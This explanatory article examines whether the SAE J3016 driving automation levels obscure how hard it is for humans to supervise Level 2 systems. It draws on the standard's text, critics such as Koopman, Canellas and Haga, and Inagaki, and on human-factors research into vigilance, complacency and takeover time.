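# Do the SAE driving automation levels hide the difficulty of human supervision?

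## The SAE levels and what Level 2 asks of the driver

The SAE levels classify driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5 by how much of the driving a machine does. SAE International, an association of engineers that publishes technical standards for vehicles, defines them in document J3016. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its own speed while a human driver watches the road and corrects the car when it goes wrong. Much of the criticism of the scale concerns whether people can do that job well.

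BMW's Motorway Assistant is a current example. Market analysts at S&P Global (2026) report that it allows hands-off driving on motorways at up to 130 km/h and changes lanes once the driver has confirmed the move by eye gaze. On an ordinary trip, the driver joins the motorway and switches the system on, and the car holds its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. When it comes up behind a slower lorry, the driver confirms the lane change with a look and the car moves out, without the driver touching the wheel or pedals.

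SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, April 2021) gives examples of the work left to the driver. In one, a Level 2 feature is running in stop-and-go traffic when a faulty brake caliper makes the car pull slightly to the left under braking. The driver sees the car leaving its lane and either corrects the steering or switches the feature off. In another, which involves only adaptive cruise control (cruise control that keeps a gap to the car in front), the system lets the gap shrink in a curve, and the driver notices and brakes. SAE mentions no warning in either case, so the driver has to notice the problem unprompted, even after many uneventful kilometres.

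### The driving task and the six levels

SAE's name for the real-time work of driving in traffic is the *dynamic driving task*. It has six parts:

- steering
- accelerating and braking
- monitoring the surroundings, which means detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events and preparing to respond
- carrying out the response
- planning manoeuvres
- making the vehicle conspicuous with lights, horn, signals and gestures

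Choosing a destination, a route and a departure time falls outside the task.

Monitoring and responding together make up *object and event detection and response*. A driver does all of this when they see a pedestrian at the kerb, realise that she is about to cross, get ready to brake and then brake. A Level 2 feature does some of it too, since it must detect the lane lines to hold a lane and the car ahead to keep a gap. SAE describes this ability as limited. The feature cannot recognise or respond to some events, so the driver has to handle them. SAE does not specify how many such events there may be, or how often a driver should expect to meet one.

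The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a feature is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds, weather or times of day. SAE's examples include an adaptive cruise control for fully access-controlled freeways in fair weather. According to SAE, Level 3 and 4 features monitor these limits and prevent their own use outside them, but Level 1 and 2 features don't have to. A driver may therefore be able to switch on a motorway feature on a road it wasn't designed for.

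A feature's level also depends on who or what performs the *fallback*. This means either taking over the driving or bringing the car to a stable stop when the automation fails or the car is about to leave the operational design domain. The table shows who has each job while a feature is on.

| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Object and event detection and response | Fallback | Operational design domain |
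|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Limited |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited |
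| 5 | Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The levels apply to features rather than whole cars. The same car can have a Level 1 cruise control and a Level 3 traffic-jam system, and its level at any moment depends on which feature is on, so "a Level 2 car" is shorthand for a car with a Level 2 feature engaged. To rank above Level 0, a feature must do its part of the driving continuously. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, so it is Level 0. Conventional cruise control is also Level 0, because it holds a set speed regardless of what is happening ahead.

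The manufacturer decides a feature's level, and the table lists the minimum capabilities for each level. A feature that handles nearly everything on the road therefore stays at Level 2 as long as its maker expects a driver to supervise it.

### The line between Level 2 and Level 3

The most important boundary in the scheme is between Levels 2 and 3. SAE International's public chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), groups Levels 0 to 2 as driver support and Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving. The text of J3016 uses "driver support" only for Levels 1 and 2, since Level 0 involves no continuous automation. According to the chart, you are driving when you use driver support, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering".

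The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) makes the same distinction in plainer words. In its public chart, *Levels of Automation*, Levels 0, 1 and 2 all have the caption "You drive, you monitor." From Level 3 upwards, the system drives. NHTSA has also renamed Level 2 "Additional Driver Assistance", which avoids the word "automation" in SAE's "Partial Driving Automation".

A Level 3 system is an *automated driving system*, meaning that it performs the whole dynamic driving task while engaged. During that time, SAE calls the person in the driver's seat a *fallback-ready user* instead of a driver. This person need not supervise but must take over when the system requests it or when the vehicle evidently fails. SAE calls the necessary state of mind "receptivity" and compares it to hearing a fire alarm, which a person can notice without having watched it. *Supervising* a Level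 1 or 2 feature, by contrast, means monitoring its performance, responding when it does something inappropriate, and doing the rest of the driving task.

The two roles also get different amounts of warning. A Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds after it asks the user to intervene. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system for motorways, gives ten seconds' warning, according to *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), part of the International Energy Agency's yearly review of the electric car market. SAE promises no comparable warning at lower levels. In one of its Level 1 examples, a camera fails and the steering feature switches off at the moment the fault message appears. The person using the less capable system therefore gets less time to react, which is reasonable only if that person was watching all along.

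SAE International lists four duties for the Level 2 driver, which apply "at all times":

1. Perform whatever part of the dynamic driving task the system does not perform.
2. Supervise the system, and intervene as necessary to maintain operation of the vehicle.
3. Determine whether and when to engage and disengage the system.
4. Take over the entire dynamic driving task immediately, whenever that is necessary or the driver wishes it.

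SAE gives the Level 1 driver these same duties, almost word for word. Its definitions change only what the system controls, from steering or speed at Level 1 to both at Level 2, but the difference for the driver is larger. A driver with adaptive cruise control still has to steer, and can hardly do so without looking at the road. At Level 2 the driver can go for long stretches without steering, but must keep watching without that physical task. The third duty requires knowledge as well as attention, since a driver can judge when to use a feature only by knowing where it stops working.

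A Chinese court applied the same allocation of roles to an extreme case, which the lawyer Tian Yongwei described in *当汽车越来越智能，谁为方向盘上的风险买单*, a November 2026 discussion in 法治日报 (Legal Daily). In September 2025 a drunk man drove out of his residential compound, activated his car's Level 2 system, moved to the passenger seat and went to sleep. He had installed a device that defeats the car's check on driver attention. The car stopped near his destination and blocked the road until passers-by called the police. The court held that a person who activates a Level 2 system is still the one driving, and sentenced him to a month and a half of detention and a fine of 4,000 yuan for dangerous driving. SAE likewise holds that a driver who neglects the road keeps the role of driver.

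### History and current edition

SAE first issued J3016 in January 2014, and the scale has hardly changed since. SAE International's *J3016* (2016), the September 2016 revision, states that it keeps the original level names, numbers and functional distinctions. SAE revised the document again in June 2018 as SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018).

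SAE worked on the April 2021 edition with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which published a technically equivalent text under its own number. The main changes were clearer language on the difference between Levels 3 and 4 and new terms for remote support of vehicles, according to SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). SAE also gave Level 1 and 2 systems the collective name "driver support" that year, according to SAE International's *SAE Update* (2021). SAE's tenth-anniversary retrospective, *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), says the document began as a common technical terminology and expanded over time to recognise the human roles.

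J3016 is voluntary and sets no requirements for systems. SAE calls the levels "descriptive and informative, rather than normative". Governments adopted the scale anyway. The US Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent body, used the six levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, and the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking wrote that this made J3016 the de facto global standard.

The 2021 text is still current, though a revision is under way. ISO's catalogue lists the first edition of *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, from August 2021, as the published version. ISO has classed that edition as due for revision, in a stage of its process that ended on 30 October 2025. DIN, the German standards body, lists the revision under the same title, with a start date of 8 August 2023 and a planned number that includes "CD", for committee draft.

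### How common Level 2 is

The IEA estimates that around half of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 had Level 2 systems, which can automate steering and speed control together, up from less than 1% a decade earlier. Most of these systems require hands on the wheel and work mainly on highways. Hands-free systems, which the industry calls "Level 2+" although SAE has no such level, made up 10% of 2025 sales in China and 6% in the United States.

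China leads in adopting Level 2 driver assistance. Between January and late July 2026, 70.5% of new passenger cars there had it, and 34.2% had the more advanced kind that follows a navigation route. Guo Shougang, a department head at the industry ministry, gave these figures at a press event (张, 2026, *工信部：2026年我国L2级组合驾驶辅助功能乘用车渗透率达到70.5%*). They are comparable with figures from elsewhere because China's level definitions broadly parallel SAE's, according to the reference list *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026).

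Across Europe's five largest markets (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom), the Level 2 share of new cars rose from 22% in 2022 to 35% in 2025, according to JATO Dynamics' *Self driving tech outpaces policy*. The available figures for the United States are older and less direct. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, examined data from nine manufacturers and found that adaptive cruise control and lane centring were each fitted to more than half of new vehicles by 2023. A Level 2 car needs both working together, so the share of Level 2 cars may have been lower.

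Several carmakers are retreating from Level 3, where the person need not supervise. BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the 7 Series this year, Stellantis shelved its programme in 2025, and Mercedes-Benz has left Drive Pilot out of its latest model update. S&P Global attributes the retreat to high cost, weak demand, slow regulation and manufacturers' liability for what a Level 3 system does. At Level 2 the driver remains responsible, and the manufacturer can offer many of the same functions with cheaper hardware. For now, then, the industry is relying on human supervision in private cars. China is a partial exception, because it approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025 for use in limited areas.

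### The charges against the scale

Safety engineers and human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, make three criticisms of this scheme. They say SAE assigns the driver the job of catching the system's mistakes without considering whether an ordinary person can do it. They also object that Level 2 covers everything from simple lane centring to automation that completes most trips without help, although the supervisor's job may be quite different in each. Finally, they say SAE ignores what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called the "ironies of automation". She argued that automation leaves people with the tasks they do worst and deprives them of the practice they need to do them.

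## What the standard says about supervision and how critics read it

Critics charge that SAE gives drivers the job of supervising automation without asking whether they can do it. This is partly a claim about the text of J3016. Much of what SAE wrote about supervision in the 41-page document is in notes, examples and a closing discussion, well away from the table of levels.

### The driver's role on paper

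SAE International defines each level by the "role" that the human and the machine play. In the scope clause, it says a person's role is the one expected given the system's design, not necessarily what the person does. Under clause 8.2, for example, a Level 3 user who has "improperly fallen asleep" in the driver's seat is still the fallback-ready user, though unable to respond to a request.

The rule makes sense, because if a feature changed level whenever its driver picked up a phone, nobody could assign it a level. But the rule also means that evidence about how real drivers behave can never count against a classification. Even if nearly everyone who used a Level 2 feature stopped watching the road, it would still be classified as one that drivers supervise.

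SAE's definitions set more requirements for the person at Level 3 than at Level 2. The fallback-ready user at Level 3 must be "properly qualified and able to operate the vehicle" and receptive to requests. The driver at Level 2 is defined only as a user who performs some or all of the driving task in real time. SAE may have assumed that drivers hold licences. But a licence shows that someone can drive, and supervising a machine that drives is a different skill.

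Two further clauses widen the supervisor's job. In clause 3.17, SAE reserves the term "system failure" for malfunctions that stop a system from reliably doing its share of the driving. Momentary lapses by a Level 1 or 2 feature don't count if they come from "inherent design limitations". If a Level 2 car drives towards a stopped lorry because it wasn't designed to recognise one, SAE doesn't class this as a system failure, and braking for the lorry is part of the driver's ordinary work. In clause 8.11, SAE includes "undiagnosed driving automation system errors" among the events that someone must detect and respond to. At Level 2 this is the driver's job, so the driver has to watch the system as well as the road.

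SAE does not specify how closely the driver must watch the road. In a note to clause 3.18.2, it observes that drivers look away briefly to tune a radio or adjust the cabin and still monitor the road competently, so monitoring need not be continuous watching. The note applies to every vehicle without an engaged automated driving system, including Level 2 cars. SAE thus applies an observation about manual driving to supervision, without considering whether drivers who look away like this still monitor competently when they are not steering or using the pedals.

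### Who checks the driver, and who checks the limits

Clause 3.18.1, on monitoring the user, is the passage most relevant to the dispute. SAE defines this monitoring as assessing whether, and to what degree, people perform the role the system's makers have specified for them. In one note, SAE describes it as a likely countermeasure for misuse or abuse, "including over-reliance due to complacency". In another, SAE calls it primarily useful at Levels 2 and 3. SAE reasons that evidence from the road had shown no significant misuse at Level 1, and that from Level 4 upwards the car can bring itself to a safe stop.

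SAE recognizes complacency and treats Level 2 as the point where it starts to matter, but attaches no consequence to this. Monitoring the user is not part of the definition of Level 2 or one of the system's duties.

A Level 2 system has few duties. It must control steering and speed, and disengage at once when the driver asks. SAE's list for Level 3 has six entries, and most of the additions are jobs the driver does at Level 2, such as enforcing the operating limits (note to clause 5.4).

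| Job while the feature is in use | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the feature within its operational design domain | Driver | System |
| Notice that those conditions are about to end | Driver | System |
| Notice a failure of the automation | Driver | System |
| Notice an evident failure elsewhere in the vehicle | Driver | Fallback-ready user |
| Warn the person in time to take over | No one has this duty | System |
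| Check that the person is attending | Optional | Optional |

Makers can do more than the minimum, and SAE notes that some Level 2 cars may brake to a full stop if the driver shows no sign of still supervising. It mentions this only to explain that such a stop is not a "failure mitigation strategy", a term it reserves for Level 3 and above.

### What a level certifies

J3016 sets no requirements, so its levels do not indicate how well a system performs. In clause 8.1, SAE considers it wrong to call a feature "non-compliant" or "unsafe" because it does not meet the definition of a particular level. By the same reasoning, meeting the definition of Level 2 does not show that a feature is safe.

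SAE says in clause 8.2 that no complete set of tests could establish the level of an automated driving system, so the level reflects what the manufacturer intended, informed by its own development and testing. SAE also says that the manufacturer "defines the proper use of that feature". For Level 2, the same company therefore decides that its customers must supervise and writes the instructions for supervising, but SAE does not ask it to find out whether customers manage to supervise.

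SAE also assigns levels by design intent, and it insists that a prototype designed for Level 4 is a Level 4 vehicle even while a test driver supervises it and intervenes. The test driver does much the same job as a Level 2 driver, though the Level 4 label implies no supervision. Classifying prototypes this way has consequences for regulation.

The standard also gives little detail on what drivers should know. SAE expects manufacturers to communicate the capabilities and limits of automated driving systems, for example in an owner's manual, but the sentence stating this covers only Levels 3 to 5. The standard bases the Level 2 user's role partly on instructions, which implies that users receive them. It doesn't specify what those instructions should contain, although the Level 2 driver has to judge when to switch the feature on.

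In Clause 8.3, SAE calls the level numbers nominal, meaning that they are names and not ranks. Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2, and engineers should never speak of Level 2.5.

### Leftover tasks and foreseeable crashes

Canellas and Haga (2020), researchers on automation in aviation and military operations, base their argument in *Unsafe At Any Level* on the list of the Level 2 driver's duties. The first duty is to perform whatever remains of the driving task. They identify this as *leftover allocation*, their field's term for when designers automate everything the technology permits and assume that a human will do the rest. Nobody has designed the remaining tasks as a job, and they may not form a coherent one. They consist largely of monitoring, which people do poorly over long periods, according to research that Canellas and Haga trace back to the 1950s.

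The critics also see problems with the driver's later duties. The driver must decide when it is appropriate to engage or disengage the system, but many of the system's tasks depend on one another in ways that a driver cannot see. They think clause 8.2 makes this harder because the level depends on the manufacturer's intention. They think clause 8.4 does too, because it allows one car to offer features at several levels, and the driver must keep track of which is on. The driver must also take over the whole task immediately, and SAE does not discuss how the car should help with that.

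To show how odd the arrangement is, some critics imagine that you are on a two-person team with a task to complete, but only your teammate has the instructions. You know that your teammate may at some point be unable to continue, that you will then have to take over without warning and finish the task, and that any failure will be entirely your fault.

Canellas and Haga then make a legal argument. A designer can be liable for an accident if scientists already knew that accidents of that kind were systematically related to a precaution the designer did not take. They apply this to the death of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer whose Tesla hit a highway barrier in California in March 2018. Tesla said the crash could have happened only if Huang was not paying attention. Canellas and Haga argue that the crash was foreseeable, because the research predicts inattention from someone in Huang's position,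 and that he was therefore not exclusively to blame.

The textual part of this case is sound. SAE phrases the duty as "the remainder of the DDT not performed by the driving automation system" (DDT is the dynamic driving task), which is leftover allocation almost by definition. SAE's text also gives the legal part some support that Canellas and Haga do not use. In the 2021 edition, SAE notes that users may over-rely on a system through complacency, and that monitoring them is a countermeasure. A manufacturer that consulted this edition would find it awkward to argue later that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

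Canellas and Haga's case against the levels is weaker than their case against the cars. They describe both the vehicle designs and the deaths as symptoms of a larger failed system, the levels themselves. But their legal argument concerns a designer who omits a precaution, and they offer no evidence that any designer did so because of J3016. They also complain that the levels describe only what the automation can do. That is true of the level names but hardly true of the definitions, which give the Level 2 driver four duties and the system two.

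In the definition they quote, the driver intervenes as necessary to maintain "safe operation of the vehicle", but the 2021 edition has only "operation of the vehicle". The earlier wording appears in the 2018 edition and, according to lecture slides by the Japanese engineer Inagaki (2016), in the 2016 edition. SAE's published rationale for the 2021 edition mentions clarifications in general but does not explain this one. Perhaps SAE wanted to keep judgements about safety out of a document that it does not regard as a safety standard. The change makes the purpose of supervision less clear, although the driver must still respond appropriately to objects and events.

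### A feature can conform and still be unsafe

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a narrower complaint that is harder to answer. He accepts that J3016 is not a safety standard and is not presented as one, but he argues in *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021) that a vehicle that does only the bare minimum for Level 2 is unlikely to be safe.

Koopman argues that safety at Level 2 depends on the driver's continuous vigilance, because the automation may fail to detect an object or respond to it properly. He adds that people supervise automation poorly, and do worse as it improves. Driver monitoring could compensate for this, but SAE leaves it optional. He therefore concludes that a safe Level 2 vehicle must meet SAE's definition and also have "effective" monitoring, which ensures that the driver pays enough attention. In 2021 he declined to name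 a technology for this because evidence from large-scale use was not yet available.

Koopman's *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* explains why instructions alone are not enough. A drive can go from uneventful to fatal in a few seconds, but a supervisor who has tuned out can easily need tens of seconds to understand the situation again.

Nothing in J3016 contradicts Koopman's finding, and clause 8.1 if anything confirms it. If the levels are not a judgement of performance, a buyer who reads "Level 2" in a brochure learns who is supposed to watch the road but not whether the arrangement is safe. The finding is a warning to people who read more than that into the label.

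Koopman also criticises the Level 3 requirement that the user respond to an "evident" vehicle failure even if the system issues no request. A failure that is evident to an automotive engineer may mean nothing to anyone else, and Koopman has seen people drive on a completely flat tyre without noticing. A user who is allowed to ignore the road may be absorbed in a film when a wheel comes off in fast rush-hour traffic, and will probably hit another vehicle before regaining control.

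He is a little hard on SAE when he reads the text as requiring only a few seconds' warning if the automation itself fails. Under another note to clause 5.4, the system issues its request "within sufficient time" for the user to respond appropriately. But SAE doesn't specify how long "sufficient" is, and it doesn't promise any request for something like a broken suspension part.

### When nobody responds to the request

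Toshiyuki Inagaki of the University of Tsukuba and Thomas Sheridan, who originated the idea of levels of automation in 1978, asked what happens at Level 3 if the system requests a takeover and the user does not respond. Inagaki presented their analysis in slides for a symposium in March 2018.

In the 2016 edition of J3016, a Level 3 system disengages "an appropriate time" after it requests that the user take over, and SAE kept that wording in 2021. If that time is ten seconds, a car at 120 km/h travels 333 metres before the system disengages, and no one is driving after that if the user still has not responded.

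Inagaki and Sheridan compared four ways of designing the handover:

- **Basic:** the system asks the user to take over within a set time, then disengages whatever happens. This is how they read J3016.
- **Confirmed:** the system disengages only once it has established that the user is driving. Otherwise it continues and tries to bring the car to a safe stop.
- **Veto:** the user may refuse within the set time, and the system then continues towards a safe stop. If the user does nothing, it disengages.
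- **Immediate:** the system asks and disengages at once.

They ranked the designs by expected utility, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. Let *p* be the probability that the user takes over, *a* the value of a successful takeover, *b* the value of a stop performed by the system, and *c* the harm from a car that nobody controls. The expected utility is *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c* for the basic design and *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* for the confirmed design. The confirmed design is better by (1 − *p*)(*b* + *c*), which is positive unless every user always responds. It ranks first, followed by the veto design, the basic design and the immediate design.

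Inagaki concluded that Level 3 in its basic form is not worth pursuing. The design Inagaki considered best did not fit any level in the 2016 edition. It relies on the user to perform the fallback first, which excludes it from Level 4, but it performs the fallback itself if the user fails to, which goes beyond Level 3. It did match "High Automation" in the original 2014 edition. Despite SAE's assurance of continuity, Inagaki describes the two editions as similar only in appearance.

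The ranking follows almost directly from the assumptions, since it is hard to see why anyone would prefer a system that stops controlling a car while it is still moving. This is a valid criticism of the definition, but it applies to actual Level 3 cars only if they do no more than the definition requires, and SAE's 2021 text describes some that do more. A Level 3 feature may bring the car to a safe stop in some circumstances, and a vehicle may stop in its lane if the user ignores a request to intervene. Both are optional for the maker, as is driver monitoring at Level 2.

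Inagaki's slides also describe a difficulty with Koopman's remedy. A camera can detect where drivers are looking, but they may still be thinking about something else. And if a driver ignores the warnings, the designer has to choose whether the system keeps warning them or switches itself off after a time. Switching off hands the car to a driver the system has just classified as inattentive, which may leave no one in control. SAE takes no position on this choice.

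### A scale built around the machine

Critics also fault the scale for leaving out where the machine does its share of the driving and how well the person and the machine work together.

In its section on operational design domains, SAE acknowledges that what a system does and the conditions in which it does it are independent axes, and says it combined them into one set of levels "for simplicity". In its own example, driverless shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have qualified as Level 4 for decades, even though a Level 3 feature for open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. J3016 likewise gives the same duties to a driver supervising on a quiet motorway and one supervising among cyclists and parked vans, but the second has far more to watch.

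Canellas and Haga distinguish two questions a designer might ask, "who does what" and "how to work together". J3016 addresses only the first. They also cite Sheridan, who wrote that levels of automation were never meant to prescribe designs and gave the driving levels as a key example of levels that do not suit their context. Sorting by what the system does also sorts by the user's duties, as SAE would argue in its defence, because a change in one changes the other. But the scale does not measure how difficult a duty is, which can change while the duty stays the same.

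Inagaki suggests that SAE should perhaps have called the levels "modes", since a higher number does not mean a better system. SAE also denies in clause 8.3 that higher levels are better, but some of its wording implies otherwise. SAE says it added distinctions to an earlier German scheme to provide "a step-wise progression through the levels". This does not strictly contradict clause 8.3, because the steps count automated tasks, not merit. But most people who see a scale from 0 to 5, with "Full Driving Automation" at the top, will read it as a ranking and see Level 2 as an early step toward something better. They are less likely to think of supervising a Level 2 system as a demanding job in its own right.

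### SAE's reply

Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, answered the critics in a 2021 interview with Brooke and Visnic, two editors at SAE's media division. She called J3016 a convention that could have been different but is comprehensive and coherent, and said people could not have these arguments without its vocabulary. She compared it to a constitution, with other SAE documents filling in the detail. A separate committee on safety and human factors had published J3114, a set of definitions, and was preparing J3196, with guidance on driver monitoring. She also said that every Level 2 system on the road had some form of monitoring.

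The constitutional comparison is a fair answer to anyone who blames J3016 for lacking a test of driver monitoring, because J3016 is a set of definitions. Other documents go into more detail, and there are more of them now. ISO's *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025) deals specifically with Level 2. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Partially Automated In-Lane Driving Systems (PADS)* (2026), a draft revision of a 2018 standard, sets out minimum functions, basic elements of the driver interface, reactions to failure and test procedures. How much protection these documents offer depends on who has to follow them. SAE also left J3114, its own document on human factors, off J3016's list of references, so an engineer who looks there for the driver's role won't find it.

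Her claim about monitoring needs qualifying. By her own account, the most common kind sensed touch and torque on the steering wheel. Tesla's version had proved easy to defeat with a counterweight, and some users had left the driver's seat. Tesla was only then starting to use a cabin camera. "Some form" of monitoring in 2021 therefore included systems well short of what Koopman calls effective. The claim also describes only the market at that time, since a maker could have removed the equipment and still had a Level 2 car.

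Wendling also described J3016 as an engineering standard that is "not really aimed at the general public", who have the simplified chart instead. This is the weakest part of the defence, because SAE's aims for the document are much wider. Its guiding principles include being useful in "law, media, and public discourse". Its first listed purpose is to clarify the human driver's role, and its second is to help settle the scope of laws and regulations. A reference work with those aims is open to the complaint that it describes the driver's role incompletely, even if it sets no requirements for cars.

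Carmakers were not satisfied on this point either. Auto Innovators (2022), whose members make nearly 99 percent of the cars and light trucks sold in the United States, wrote to the chair of SAE's task force about "persistent confusion among consumers and policymakers". The confusion was about how Level 2 differs from the levels above it, particularly in what the person in the driver's seat is responsible for. The association praised SAE's 2021 chart and asked to discuss further changes to J3016 or its supporting material. PAVE's *L2 Driver Monitoring Principles*, which present the industry's approach, link some consumers' confusion about their role to complacency, misuse and, in some cases, crashes. Carmakers have an interest in attributing crashes to misunderstanding rather than to the design of their products. Even so, both documents are evidence against the idea that only engineers need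 to understand the levels.

Wendling mentioned one reason the public version is hard to get right. Her colleagues had tried to show the levels in pictures but gave up because they found no correct way to draw object and event detection and response. Steering and speed are easy to illustrate, but detection and response, which a Level 2 driver is still responsible for, is mostly looking and thinking, so it can be hard to tell by watching whether someone is doing it.

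She was firmest in rejecting "Level 2+". She said "there are no in-betweens", because a person either has to supervise or doesn't. This is sensible as a rule about responsibility, since a driver who believes half the job is gone is dangerous. She then said that a driver using Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free system, must be ready to take over "with or without notice at any time", for instance when something falls off the truck ahead. Canellas and Haga had given almost the same instructions to the second member of their imaginary team.

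## Human factors theory: why supervising reliable automation is hard

People had to take over from machines at short notice in control rooms and cockpits long before they had to do it in cars. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why they struggle to do so, mainly in chemical and power plants. One irony, Bainbridge argued, is that engineers automate to depend less on people, yet the human contribution may become more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced.

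Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, connects Bainbridge's paper with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in the US. Operator errors had contributed to the accident, and managers, designers and regulators called for systems without operators. Bainbridge answered that automation doesn't remove human error, because designers make errors too. Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, counted 1,800 scholarly works citing her paper by November 2016. He considered the problems it described unresolved as companies developed automated road vehicles.

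### The leftover tasks

Bainbridge traced these problems to designers automating what they can and leaving the rest to the operator. She warned that this can leave operators with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and little support. Her argument applies almost unchanged to cars, and Canellas and Haga recognised the same leftover allocation in the duties SAE gives the Level 2 driver.

In a plant, operators are left to monitor the automation and, when something goes wrong, to take over or call a more experienced colleague, but a driver has no colleague to call. Bainbridge also observed that automation can make the difficult parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts. Holding a lane is easy, but it gives drivers a reason to look at the road and lets them feel a crosswind through the wheel. Once the car holds the lane, drivers have to watch the road mainly in case the car makes a mistake.

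### Watching for something that hardly ever happens

Bainbridge's best-known argument draws on vigilance research. Even highly motivated people, she wrote, cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The decline in detection during such monitoring is called the *vigilance decrement*. She concluded that nobody can monitor for unlikely faults, so an audible alarm must do it instead.

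The half-hour figure does not apply neatly to driving, because traffic moves and roads bend, so a driver has more to look at than someone watching a steady dial. Bainbridge's remedy, an alarm, applies even less well. An alarm can sound only for a condition that the equipment detects, and many dangerous Level 2 errors are failures to detect something. A car that has not recognised a stopped lorry cannot warn the driver about it. Bainbridge raised a similar problem in industrial plants when she asked who would notice a fault in the alarm system.

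She added that operators will not monitor automation effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. This is *automation complacency*. Unlike the vigilance decrement, which a break may relieve, complacency can grow over months of uneventful trips and be present in the first minute of the next one. People have limited attention, so complacency is not simply laziness. It usually makes sense to watch things less closely when they hardly ever fail, but in a car a single failure can be fatal.

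Managers sometimes try to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Requiring drivers to tug the steering wheel periodically has the same weakness, since they can do this without looking up. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply Bainbridge's idea to their own field and its reliance on training, procedures, design and automation. They are concerned with solutions that make a problem worse. A camera that checks the driver's gaze could make inattention worse if drivers learned to wait for its warning before looking up.

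Bainbridge's most severe charge was that monitoring can be impossible even for someone who pays attention. A plant installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better and faster than people, then assigns an operator to check them. The operator cannot follow each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. Drivers have an easier task because they can see whether the car is in its lane, but they cannot directly see whether it has detected a cyclist. They may find out only when it fails to slow down, and by then they have lost some of the time they needed to brake.

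A person is *out of the loop* when they no longer follow a process closely enough to take it over quickly. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley lists three causes in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*: poor monitoring (including misplaced trust), changes in the information that reaches the person, and passive instead of active processing. For example, a person who watches someone else steer takes in less than a person who steers. Her paper *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum" in which operators know less about what is happening, and become less likely to take over successfully, as a system becomes more automated and more reliable.

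### Fading skill and an out-of-date picture

Operators who only monitor also get worse at taking over. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly the timing and size of each correction, so a former expert may perform like a novice when taking over. By then something has usually gone wrong, and controlling the process takes more skill than usual.

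Knowledge also fades without use. According to Bainbridge, people recall knowledge efficiently when they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

Car drivers are better off here, at least for now, because most Level 2 systems work mainly on highways and their users still drive themselves through towns. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) raises the more specific worry that drivers who let the car handle frequent, minor hazards get less practice for the serious ones, which remain their responsibility. Safety suffers if their skill at handling moderately difficult hazards declines faster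 than engineers can automate that task. Kaber gives no figures for either rate. The argument probably applies most strongly to people who learn to drive with lane centring already switched on.

Operators also need to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge reported that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. They were working out predictions and decisions to use later, which takes longer than reading the dials. A driver needs a smaller picture, which includes who is alongside, what is braking ahead and which way the road bends. Rebuilding it may take only seconds, but the driver may have no longer than that before having to act.

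Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because people rarely have to intervene in them. She suggested a short period of manual control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of specific responses.

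The cognitive scientist Donald Norman writes in *The Human Side of Automation* (2014) that many pilots return to high-quality simulators every six months, while drivers seldom receive any training after they pass their test. Ordinary driving tests do not examine the ability to combat boredom during routine automated driving, which *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types*, a white paper from MIT's AgeLab, lists among the new skills that drivers need.

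### Seconds instead of minutes

Time separates driving most sharply from Bainbridge's examples. An airliner at cruising height may take several minutes to reach the ground, as Norman points out, while a driver in trouble has one or two seconds. At 70 mph, or about 113 km/h, a car covers 31.3 metres every second. If the driver takes *t* seconds to start braking, the car needs a total distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

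to stop, where *v* is its speed and *a* its deceleration. Hard braking on a dry road gives roughly 7 metres per second squared, so the braking itself takes 70 metres. The table applies this to a stationary vehicle that comes into view 120 metres ahead and that the car does not detect. The response times are illustrative, not measurements of real drivers.

| Time before braking | Distance covered in that time | Total distance to stop | Outcome |
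|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 47 m | 117 m | Stops 3 m short |
| 3 seconds | 94 m | 164 m | Hits at about 55 mph |
| 5 seconds | 156 m | 226 m | Hits at 70 mph |
| 10 seconds | 313 m | 383 m | Hits at 70 mph |

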